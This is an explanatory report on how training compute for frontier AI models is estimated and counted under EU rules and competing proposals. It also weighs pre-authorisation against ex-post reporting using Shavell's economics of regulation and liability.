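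Erben and colleagues also present a larger comparison, of 23 models in Epoch's database whose developers had disclosed enough to use both methods. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. If each factor is the larger estimate divided by the smaller, at least one pair must have differed by more than a factor of two, because factors between 1 and 2 that average 1.4 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.5.

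Both comparisons measure disagreement between estimates, and nobody had the true totals to check them against. Erben and colleagues stress that both methods are approximations, because software settings and the chips' instructions affect how many operations the hardware performs. An error shared by both estimates would not show up in the comparison.

The study proposes that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. Its annex instead recommends the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower. When the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the geometric mean is about 18% above the lower one. For the quarter-sized Llama, it would be 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. Averaging reduces the effect of a mistake in one estimate, but it doesn't help if both are too low.

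Experts disagree about which method to prefer. In its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, calls the architecture-based method more precise and often preferable. The Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Epoch AI also prefers to count operations when it has the necessary details.

Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware-based method for regulation, because developers can report chips and hours without revealing a model's design or the size of its dataset. The method also covers unusual kinds of training that have no formula for calculating compute. But it cannot show how much compute each training technique used, which matters if the law counts some techniques and excludes others.

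### Where errors come from

Chips run faster when they use less precise numbers. An H100's peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers, so applying the 16-bit speed to an 8-bit run gives half the correct total. Many runs use mixed precision, with different formats for different parts of the calculation, so a hardware-based estimate has to use the peak speed for the format in each phase. If jobs with different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed for the smallest format, although this may overstate the total.

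An architecture-based estimate avoids this problem, since the Commission counts all operations the same at any precision. Erben and colleagues suggest an exception for BitNet, an experimental design that uses one-bit numbers. They calculate that BitNet could reduce the six in the formula to as little as 0.16, but they base this on the energy saved per operation, whereas the legal thresholds count operations.

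Estimates for sparse models can be wrong if they count the wrong parameters. A mixture-of-experts model contains many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each token, so only the active parameters belong in the formula. For a model with 500 billion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, trained on 20 trillion tokens, the correct estimate is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Counting all 500 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. The Commission's version of the formula uses the total number of parameters, but the Commission limits it to dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

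In a finer kind of sparsity, developers set half of the parameters to zero in a regular pattern so that the chips can skip them. The architecture-based estimate should then leave out the zeros, and the hardware-based estimate should use the chip's peak speed for that pattern. Parameters that a developer freezes during later training also require less compute, about four operations per token instead of six.

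The token count has to include repeated passes over the same data. In one of the Commission's examples, a model is trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens in total. A developer that counted only distinct tokens would report less than 1% of the true figure. Estimates can also be off by a factor of two because some software counts a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while chip makers count it as two.

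The simple formula underestimates compute for long inputs, because attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, attention adds a fraction of roughly n ÷ 12w to the formula's total, where n is the number of tokens in the input and w is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token). Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so attention adds about 4% for its usual inputs of 8,192 tokens and about two-thirds for inputs of 131,072 tokens. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 5% of Llama's training used these very long texts. The overall correction is therefore about 7%, which almost exactly accounts for the gap between 3.8 × 10^25 and 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer that trained mostly on very long texts would need the detailed calculation.

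The Commission's test for when the simple formula is safe to use seems to contain a mistake. A footnote to the guidelines says the number of parameters should be significantly larger than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. For an input of 131,072 tokens, that is about 11,000 parameters. Every modern language model has far more, so all of them would pass the test, even if attention made up a large part of their training compute. The Commission probably meant the model's width, not its number of parameters.

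Hardware failures are frequent but have little effect on total training compute. Meta's paper lists more than 400 interruptions during the training of Llama 3.1 405B, 148 of them from faulty chips. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures about every three hours reduced utilisation by only 1%, probably because Meta saved its progress often and could restart from the last save. They expect a cluster of 100,000 chips to have a failure about every 30 minutes. They suggest that regulators accept average figures for the whole cluster, because a separate log for each chip would be unmanageable.

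### When a developer knows its total

A forecast of training compute can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right, because the developer's plans can change. Erben and colleagues describe six points at which a developer learns more about its final compute.

| Point | Timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design ideas, a rough parameter count, the most compute it could have |
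| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | The architecture, the amount of data, a preliminary training plan |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Settings and an architecture tested in smaller runs |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | The final configuration and the chips set aside for the run |
| Start of training | Day 0 | The first measurements of actual use |
| Completion | After 2–6 months of training | The final total |

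During infrastructure planning, a developer knows roughly how many chips it could use but not how long the run will last or what utilisation to expect. By the end of architectural design, it can make a first architecture-based estimate. Scaling experiments then provide realistic utilisation figures. When the developer commits chips to the run, it has a planned value for every input to both formulas.

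Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify the regulator at this fourth point, just before training, because earlier estimates are too uncertain and developers have already committed significant resources once training has started. They argue that this is the earliest practical time at which a developer can be said to "know", as the EU Act requires, that its model will cross the threshold. They want a fuller notice when training ends and another when the model is final. The main drawback of first notifying the regulator just before training is that it has little time to prepare.

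It is unclear how long before training developers know how much compute they will use. According to the study's table, they commit resources between a few days and two weeks before training. In their summary, Erben and colleagues write that developers are sufficiently certain one to three weeks before, but also that they typically decide how to allocate compute three to four weeks before. The researchers acknowledge that companies keep these processes largely private, and they rely on limited public information, informal conversations with employees and the argument that nobody spends so much money without planning.

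Even four weeks is short for pre-authorisation. A regulator that wants a good estimate has to wait until the developer has set its chips aside, and after that a slow decision is expensive. At the $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler assume for an H100, a cluster of 16,384 H100s costs about $700,000 a day, or nearly $10 million for two weeks. Applying earlier would avoid this cost, but the regulator would have to base its decision on a much less certain estimate.

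The six points also assume that a run has a clear beginning and end. Some developers may move to continuously training the same model, or may spend large amounts of compute improving an existing one. In those cases, Erben and colleagues suggest that notice should be due when the developer commits to a plan that it expects to cross the threshold.

Neither the JRC study nor Epoch AI's guide compares developers' forecasts with their final totals. Meta's published budget and token count are consistent, but Meta published both after the run, so they don't show how accurate its forecast was. The size of forecasting errors when a developer commits to a run, which matters most for pre-authorisation, remains unknown.

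### The Commission's 30% margin

The Commission lets developers use any method to estimate training compute, as long as they judge the estimate accurate to within 30%. It allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to get, particularly before training ends. Developers must also document the uncertainty.

The margin is 30% of the reported figure, so if a developer reports R, the true total can be anywhere from 0.7 × R to 1.3 × R. The model is certain to be below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if R is below about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP (1.3 × R < 10^25), and certain to be above it only if R is above about 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP (0.7 × R > 10^25). If R is between those two figures, the true total could be on either side of the threshold.

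| Reported | Lowest true total | Highest true total | Side of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10^24 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 9.1 × 10^24 | Below |
| 8 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^25 | Either |
| 9.5 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 1.24 × 10^25 | Either |
| 1.4 × 10^25 | 9.8 × 10^24 | 1.82 × 10^25 | Either |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^25 | 1.95 × 10^25 | Above |

Epoch AI's figure for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, falls just inside the uncertain range. If Alibaba had reported that figure, the true total could have been as high as 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP.

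The 30% margin is smaller than the average difference between the two methods in the 23-model comparison. If a developer's two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 and it reports the lower one, the higher one falls outside the margin. If it reports their geometric mean, both fall inside. The margin is easy to meet for a well-documented run. With 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP as the reported figure for Llama, for example, the margin covers every calculation in the earlier table.

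The margin is the developer's best judgement, and the Commission attaches no probability to it. The true total could fall outside the range, and it may be much more likely to fall near the middle than at the edge. The documentation can therefore help settle a close case. If a developer reports 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and can show that its uncertainty is only 3%, the model is below the threshold.

This uncertainty matters much more under a ban than under the EU's notice rule. If training above 10^25 FLOP were forbidden, an official would have to either allow runs that might exceed the limit or refuse runs that might not, unless the law included a safety margin. A higher limit would not narrow the uncertain range in relative terms. For a limit of 10^27, the range would be 7.7 × 10^26 to 1.43 × 10^27 FLOP.

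### Outsiders' estimates of closed models

Developers of closed models keep the design and weights private, so outsiders often don't know how many parameters a model has or how many chips were used to train it. Epoch AI uses the developer's published compute figure if there is one. Otherwise it prefers to count operations from the architecture and the data, and its second choice is to estimate compute from the hardware. It fills gaps with press reports or comparisons with similar runs.

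Epoch estimated that training Image GPT, an early OpenAI model that generated images, took 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. OpenAI had reported about 2,500 days of time on NVIDIA's V100 chip. To convert this to FLOP, Epoch made informed guesses about two inputs. It assumed that the training used 16-bit numbers, because a large company had trained the model in 2020, and that utilisation was 30%.

If even the hardware is unknown, Epoch can infer compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute across models whose compute is known. It then uses the curves to find how much compute would typically produce the closed model's scores. Epoch tests the result by checking that the estimate stays reasonable when it leaves out some of the scores. It may also adjust the figure based on what it knows about the developer's chips.

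Epoch gives each entry in its database one of three confidence levels, each with an interval meant to contain the true value 90% of the time.

| Confidence level | Typical basis | 90% interval | Lowest estimate whose interval is entirely above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Published figures, or one modest assumption | Within a factor of 3 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | Important details missing | Within a factor of 10 | 10^26 |
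| Speculative | Credible ranges for unpublished details | Within a factor of 31 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

Epoch classes its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 as speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. A speculative estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the EU threshold, has an interval from 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^27. The top of that interval is nearly 1,000 times the bottom, compared with less than twice the bottom for a developer's estimate that meets the Commission's margin.

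These levels can make a compute estimate look less accurate than it is. Epoch gives each entry a single level, based on whichever of compute, parameters and dataset size is most uncertain. A model with a well-documented compute total but an unknown number of parameters can therefore have a low rating. Even a total that the developer published has an interval of a factor of three, much wider than the differences between the calculations for Llama.

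The intervals also make Epoch's count of 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP less certain. For any of the 33 with an estimate below 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the interval extends below the threshold even at the highest confidence level.

Another weakness of benchmark-based estimates is that developers keep finding ways to raise scores without much more compute. Epoch tries to limit this problem by comparing models of similar efficiency. For leading language models from 2024, it used only models at least roughly as efficient as the Llama 3 family. Reasoning training makes the comparison harder because, on a curve fitted to older models, gains like o1's would look like the result of a much larger training run.

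## How counting rules change the total

Two people with perfect records of the same project can report different compute totals if they count different work. Besides running the main training job, a developer may generate training data with another model, test designs that it later drops, and train extra models to grade the main one. The same model can fall just short of 10^25 FLOP or reach nearly twice that amount, depending on which of these a rule includes.

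### Four sets of rules

EU regulators will apply the European Commission's guidelines. Erben and colleagues suggested a narrower count in their JRC study. Large developers set out their preferred rules in the Frontier Model Forum's 2024 brief. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) proposed a wider count in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, partly in response to the Forum.

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a developer uses to develop the model. Erben and colleagues count a computation if it directly changes the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The Forum lists principles but gives no general test.

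The Commission uses its wide count only for the 10^25 threshold. For the 10^23 threshold, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, it counts only compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters. One project can therefore have two correct totals under the same guidelines.

| Work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
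|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data (training material written by a model) | Counted, unless the data is public | Not counted if other models could use it | No rule | Counted, unless others released it free |
| Generating samples that the developer then rejects | Counted | Not counted | No rule | Counted |
| Abandoned experiments | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Counted |
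| Training a teacher (a model that the new one imitates) | Not counted | Not counted | No rule | Counted |
| Running a teacher | Not named, probably counted | Counted | No rule | Counted |
| Training a reward model (which scores the main model's answers) | Not counted | Not counted, unless the two models train each other | No rule | Counted |
| Merging several models' weights | Training of all the merged weights counted | Shared base counted once, plus each branch's own training | Counted if the developer trains the combined model further | Counted, unless others released them free |
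| Recomputing activations (intermediate results) to save memory | Not counted | No rule in the measuring annex | Not counted | Counted |
| Generating attempts in reinforcement learning | Not named, probably counted | Counted | No rule | Counted |

### Synthetic data and discarded work

If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, because finding the best ten required generating the rest. Generating the answers can take more compute than training on them. Generating a token takes about a third of the operations needed to train on it, because it needs only the forward pass. But if the generating model is the same size as the new one and the developer keeps one token in ten, generating the data takes more than three times as much compute as training on it once.

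The Commission exempts failed data-generation experiments whose results the developer discards. A failed experiment may be hard to tell from a set of rejected samples. Suppose a developer generates 100 samples in ten batches, drops five batches entirely and keeps two samples from each of the others. It could count all 100 samples, or call the dropped batches failed experiments and count 50.

Public synthetic data is also exempt, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. A developer could lower its total by publishing its own synthetic data, although that would help its competitors.

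Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that other models could use. They see generating it as part of building a dataset, and they don't want two companies to have different totals because one made its data and the other bought it. They also doubt that anyone can measure this compute reliably, since one developer may keep one generated answer in ten and another only one in a hundred. UltraFeedback, a set of graded answers used in training, drew on 17 models, many of them with undisclosed compute.

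These measurement problems are much worse for synthetic data from outside the company, because a developer that generates its own can look up the chip-hours, including those for rejected samples. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed accepting reasonable estimates for data from another company's model. Erben and colleagues also concede that the EU Act's explanatory text lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count, so their rule fits the Act poorly.

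Only Casper and colleagues would count abandoned experiments. The Commission leaves out exploratory research because such research improves the model only through what people learn from it. Casper and colleagues reply that training several versions and choosing the best is an essential part of development. Under their rule, a developer that gets its design right the first time has a lower total than one that needs five attempts, even if the finished models are identical.

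### Teachers, reward models and reinforcement learning

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually larger. In a joint essay with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI divides the compute into training the teacher, running the teacher to produce outputs, and training the student. The student's share can be small. Training DistilBERT, an early example, took only 3% as much compute as training its teacher, and it kept 97% of the teacher's capabilities. More recently, Meta distilled two of its Llama 4 models from a larger model, Behemoth.

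The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher. It doesn't mention the compute used to run the teacher, but its general rule seems to cover that. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, says that a small variant of a general-purpose model is also general-purpose because the original model's compute carries over. This is hard to reconcile with excluding the teacher's training, but it fits the Commission's view that everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run is the same model.

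Reward models raise a similar problem. Epoch AI argues that their quality determines how well reinforcement learning works, and that developers may generate millions of answers to build one. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train reward models. Erben and colleagues would also leave it out, but count the compute used to run a reward model during the main model's training.

In reinforcement learning, generating the model's attempts at a task can take far more compute than adjusting its parameters afterwards. Erben and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and 10^11 FLOP to learn from it, so counting only the adjustments would miss more than 99% of the total. Erben and colleagues would count the self-play, because the moves depended on the model's skill at the time and would be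 much less useful for training another model. Such attempts probably also count under the Commission's rules because they are in effect private synthetic data, although the Commission doesn't name them.

Some disputed items barely change the total. Erben and colleagues calculate that training the open model Tülu 405B on preferences between pairs of answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, including running a fixed earlier copy of the model for comparison. That is about one part in 80,000 of the model's total training compute, yet this preference training raised its average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2.

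### Merged weights and recomputation

Developers can merge models by averaging their weights. Suppose a developer makes three copies of a base model that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, trains each copy for another 10^24 FLOP, and merges them. Erben and colleagues would count the base once, for a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding up the compute behind each of the three finished models would count the base three times, for a total of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission says to include the training behind the merged weights, but doesn't say whether to count a shared base more than once.

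A developer can also build a mixture-of-experts model from existing models, in which case Erben and colleagues would count only the component with the most compute. Ten components of 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 FLOP, whereas adding them gives 10^26. The researchers acknowledge that developers could hide compute this way but know of no evidence that this is likely to become common.

Training software often discards intermediate results to free memory and calculates them again later. The Commission and the Forum leave this recomputation out of their counts because it adds nothing to the model's capabilities. If the software repeats the whole forward pass, it performs about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, a third more. Under the Commission's rules, a developer that measures the operations its chips performed would have to subtract the repeated ones. Casper and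 colleagues would count them, along with multiplications by zero, because the chips performed them. Erben and colleagues would leave out the multiplications by zero.

### The dispute over narrow counts

Casper and colleagues object to the Forum's exclusions because developers could use them to keep much of their work out of the total. They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. DeepSeek had improved V3 by distilling another of its models, R1, but that figure left out the cost of training R1. A law with the same gap would give developers a reason to move as much compute as possible into exempt activities. The example shows that a narrow total can mislead, but it is not evidence that any developer has evaded a legal threshold.

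To make evasion harder, Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report that auditors can check, with a justification for each exemption. They would also add a cost threshold, because a developer could lower its compute total by replacing machine-generated data with human-written data, which costs more but uses no FLOP.

Erben and colleagues put more weight on the threshold's purpose, which is to identify highly capable models. Nobody knows how much of the compute behind a teacher model or a data generator turns into capability in the new model, so counting all of it could exaggerate the new model's capability. It could also discourage useful techniques, such as merging, that add a lot to the total for a modest gain.

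They would also exempt developers from tracking minor items, as long as these make up less than 20% of the total and the regulator hasn't asked about them. This allowance is large near the threshold. A developer with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP of itemised work could have nearly 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP of other work, for a total of almost 1.19 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues consider such errors tolerable because they think of thresholds in factors of ten. That may be reasonable for a duty to notify but would be hard to defend for a ban.

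Counting rules also differ on safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers have no reason to do less of it. Erben and colleagues would count safety training because it is hard to separate from training that improves capabilities. The Commission exempts evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) but counts any training that changes the model's parameters.

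Casper and colleagues' rules don't always give the highest total. They exempt free resources from other developers, so a company that downloads an open model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP would count only what it added. The Commission counts the compute used to train any weights a developer starts from, so its total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. To stop developers from releasing their own resources just to exempt them, Casper and colleagues suggest that developers should still count resources they released shortly before the project, for example in the previous six months.

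### An illustration with an invented model

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the EU threshold. The developer also trains its own teacher and reward model and keeps its synthetic data private. The amounts below are invented and are in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Work | Amount | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
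|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, without recomputation | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Parameter updates in later training | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generating and scoring attempts in reinforcement learning | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Running the teacher | 0.3 | – | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Generating synthetic data, including rejected samples | 1.0 | – | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Training the teacher | 6.0 | – | – | – | 6.0 |
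| Training the reward model | 0.1 | – | – | – | 0.1 |
| Abandoned experiments | 1.5 | – | – | – | 1.5 |
| Recomputed activations | 0.8 | – | – | – | 0.8 |
| **Total** | **19.6** | **9.4** | **10.2** | **11.2** | **19.6** |
| Above 10^25 FLOP? | | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Forum's total assumes that the developer leaves out everything the brief doesn't mention. The total under Erben and colleagues' rules is just over the threshold. Running the teacher and generating the attempts make up about 8% of that total, so the developer could leave both out under the 20% allowance and report 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

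The Commission's total depends partly on how officials interpret its general rule. If they counted only the kinds of work that the guidelines name, the total would be 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, still above the threshold. The developer could then bring it down to 9.4 × 10^24 by publishing its synthetic data, without changing the model.

The Commission's total is 19% higher than the Forum's, a difference smaller than the 30% margin the Commission allows for measurement error. Even a perfect meter on every chip would not remove this difference, because someone would still have to decide which operations count towards the model's total.

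If training above 10^25 FLOP were illegal, whether an official blocked this run would depend on the counting rules. Under Casper and colleagues' rules, the teacher and the abandoned experiments could use up 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP of that limit before pre-training started, leaving room for about a quarter of the planned run. A reporting requirement could work better while the counting rules are disputed, because officials with an itemised list could work out the total under any of the four sets of rules.

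### The growth of post-training

Counting rules made less difference when pre-training used nearly all the compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, or training on example answers, took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of the compute used for pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. It raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%.

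Synthetic data can take a similar share. Epoch AI estimates that generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget, and calls this a relatively extreme case. Other work is harder to classify. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used models to create entire practice environments, with tools, tasks and grading criteria. The Commission's general rule probably covers this, but its examples don't include it.

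In 2025, Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four to five times a year. At those rates, reasoning training that began at a tenth of pre-training compute would catch up within about seven months. Growth that fast can't last, because once reasoning training uses most of a developer's chips, it can grow only as fast as the chip supply. Epoch AI still thought reasoning training could soon account for most of the training compute in leading models. Developers rarely publish how they divide compute between the two, so outsiders can't easily check whether this has happened.

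Epoch AI's database adds pre-training and post-training compute but leaves out synthetic data generation. Its list of 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP therefore follows a narrower rule than the Commission's. A model that Epoch estimates at slightly below 10^25 FLOP could be above that threshold under EU rules, even if Epoch's estimate is exactly right.

### Models without a final total

The Commission counts updates after release as development of the same model, so the total can keep rising for as long as the provider keeps training it. Suppose a provider releases a model at 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP and then spends 2 × 10^23 FLOP on updates each month. The model passes 10^25 FLOP in the fourth month.

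A pre-authorisation system that checked each job separately would approve every update, since each uses only 2% of the limit. To stop the fourth update, the system would need to keep a running total of the model's compute across jobs. By then the public would already be using a model trained with almost 10^25 FLOP, so the refusal would prevent only a small further change, which might be a security fix.

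Reporting afterwards also becomes harder, because training has no end date from which to set a deadline. A regulator could ask for the running total every quarter. In this example, the three-month report would show exactly 10^25 FLOP, which is not yet above the threshold, so the crossing would appear only in the six-month report. If notice were due when a provider committed to its training plan, as Erben and colleagues suggest, a provider that had planned a year of monthly updates would have to notify the regulator before the first one.

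Developers can also make several models from one base. Suppose the base took 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the developer uses another 5 × 10^23 to train a coding model from it and the same amount for a chat model. The coding and chat models each took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP in total, including the base, but training all three used 1.02 × 10^25. Since the Commission treats them as the same model, an official might use the larger figure. However, the coding model's extra training contributed nothing to the chat model's capabilities, which is a reason to use the smaller figure.

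The AI Office's April 2025 draft would have treated a developer's modification of its own model as a distinct model if the modification used more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission dropped this test from the final guidelines. When several variants of a base model exceed a threshold, the Forum would require a report only on the best one in a fixed period, such as six months.

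When a different company modifies a model, it can become the provider of the modified version. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission's usual test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission has fallback thresholds for companies that can't find out or estimate the original total. An operator enforcing a limit on total compute would lack the same information. It could measure the new job on its own chips, but it would have to rely on the customer or the original developer for the compute already used.

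## What theory says about blocking and reporting under uncertainty

Since the 1980s, economists have compared safety rules imposed before a risky activity with penalties imposed after it causes harm. They favour rules when the harm could exceed what a company can pay, or when victims would struggle to trace it to the company. They favour penalties when companies know much more about the risk than officials do. Both arguments apply to frontier AI training, so the theory mostly supports combining rules and penalties. In a simple model of estimation errors, a regulator who blocked runs based on a forecast alone would refuse many lawful ones near the limit. Measuring compute during the run and stopping at the limit would avoid most of those refusals, but would leave some runs unfinished.

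### The case for blocking

Supporters of pre-authorisation argue that nobody can reliably undo the spread of a dangerous model. Once the weights exist, a thief or a careless employee can copy them, and a later fine does not recover the copies. If an official refuses the run, there are no weights to copy, and the official doesn't have to prove that a particular model caused a particular harm.

Supporters can add that developers already make the forecast the rule requires. Heim and Koessler, who do not propose a ban, point out that an early estimate also lets a company secure its cluster before there are any weights to protect. Changing a plan costs a developer less than abandoning a half-finished run. If a limit applies to every developer at once, a cautious company has less reason to fear that its rivals will overtake it.

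The case for blocking a run is strongest if serious harm could happen before a regulator had time to act on a report. If a developer keeps a new model on secure servers and has to wait before releasing it, the regulator can still prevent most kinds of misuse after training. In that situation, blocking the run protects mainly against theft, secret use inside the company, and harmful actions by the model during training or testing.

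### The case for reporting

Supporters of ex-post reporting argue that officials make better decisions when they can examine a trained model than when they have only a plan. After training, officials can see how much compute the developer used, test what the model can do, and choose safeguards to match.

Reporting also avoids two drawbacks of requiring approval. Clusters don't stand idle while developers wait for permission, and the public doesn't lose useful models because of a cautious forecast.

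Penalties imposed after training can still influence decisions made before it. A developer that expects to be penalized for breaking a rule has a reason to comply, even if no official reviews its plans. But this works only if the developer thinks it will be caught and can afford to pay the penalty.

### Shavell's comparison of regulation and liability

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared regulation, which applies before harm occurs, with liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. He identified four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

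He worked out the comparison mathematically in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A company spends an amount x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would cause harm h. The best x for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) × h

Under liability, a company with assets y can pay at most y, and victims sue with probability q. The company therefore minimises:

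x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

If victims always sue and the company can pay in full, the two expressions are the same and the company takes the right amount of care. Otherwise it takes too little. Under regulation, the official does not know how much harm each company could cause, so he or she sets a single standard for all of them based on the average. Low-risk companies therefore spend too much on care and high-risk companies too little.

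Shavell illustrated this with companies that could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. The best single standard required each company to spend $86.12 on care. Whether it did better than liability depended on the companies' assets and the chance of a lawsuit.

| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better if used alone | Best standard if used together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
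| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the top two cases, the best policy combined liability with a lower regulatory standard than would be needed without liability. The most dangerous companies took more care than the standard required because they feared lawsuits. In the bottom case, liability was so weak that adding it to regulation made no difference.

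A cap on training compute is a single standard of this kind because it treats harmless and dangerous models alike if they took the same compute to train. Reporting corresponds less closely to liability. Reporting alone places almost no burden on a developer, so it deters only if the law attaches duties or penalties to what the report reveals. The EU's fines for failing to notify, for example, do not make the developer pay for any harm the model causes.

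### Shavell's conditions applied to AI training

Developers know their own designs, chips and plans far better than officials, which favours reporting. But before training, neither side knows exactly what the model will be able to do. Officials may also know things that developers don't, such as which foreign groups are trying to steal models. Shavell extended his model to cover this by adding a part of the harm that only the regulator could observe. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the best regulatory standard alongside liability was $81 when that part was large and zero when it was absent. A government therefore has a better case for acting early when it has good evidence of an unusual danger than when it is only worried.

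Large developers can pay for ordinary accidents, but some proposals for training limits aim to prevent disasters that no company could pay for. Suppose a model caused $1 trillion of harm and its developer had assets of $100 billion. The developer would pay only a tenth of the cost if a lawsuit were certain, and a twentieth on average if the chance of a lawsuit were 50%. This is probably the best argument in the literature for blocking, but it depends on how likely such disasters are, and training compute is weak evidence of that.

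Money also can't fully compensate people for death or serious injury. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that, for this reason, the best policy may combine safety rules with liability when potential victims can change how much risk they face.

Harm from AI can be hard to trace to its developer, as pollution can be hard to trace to its source. A criminal who uses a copied model to attack a hospital will not name the developer. A false compute report is even harder to discover because there may be no victim to complain. If a company faces a maximum EU fine of €600 million but sees a 10% chance of being caught, its expected fine is at most €60 million. Reporting therefore depends on outside checks, which also matter for pre-authorisation because a developer can submit a false plan.

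**Administrative costs.** Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, gives an example in which a $2,000 sprinkler system lowers a restaurant's long-term risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%. A regulator that inspects every restaurant spends $500 on each check. Under negligence, which makes careless parties pay for harm, a court checks only after a fire. Restaurants install sprinklers because they would otherwise expect to pay $4,000 in damages, so the expected cost of checking is 1% of $500, or $5 per restaurant.

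Random inspections would lower the regulator's costs, but enforcing a negligence rule would still be cheaper. When restaurants comply, courts have fewer fires to investigate, but the regulator has to keep inspecting.

This saving matters less for frontier AI because there are few large runs and society may not be willing to wait for the first disaster. The greater cost of pre-authorisation is delay. Leaving a cluster of 16,384 H100 chips idle for two weeks would cost nearly $10 million. That is almost a fifth of the cost of all the chip time Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, and far more than a team of officials would cost over the same period.

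The number of cases is also growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts, with 90% confidence, between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. The median forecast for the lower threshold is 165, compared with about 30 such models in April 2025, which means roughly three new models a month. An approval office would handle more cases than that, because the forecast covers only released models and some developers would apply for runs that they later abandon or keep private. If the threshold instead rose with the largest training run so far, covering only models within a factor of ten of it, the median forecast would be 14 to 16 new models a year.

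### Combining the two

Shavell's result on joint use suggests how a legislature might combine blocking and reporting. A lower standard of care corresponds to a higher compute limit, because a higher limit restricts developers less. If penalties after training are credible, the legislature can forbid only the very largest runs and rely on reporting for the rest. Otherwise, it has more reason to block smaller runs too, though this depends on how well compute tracks risk.

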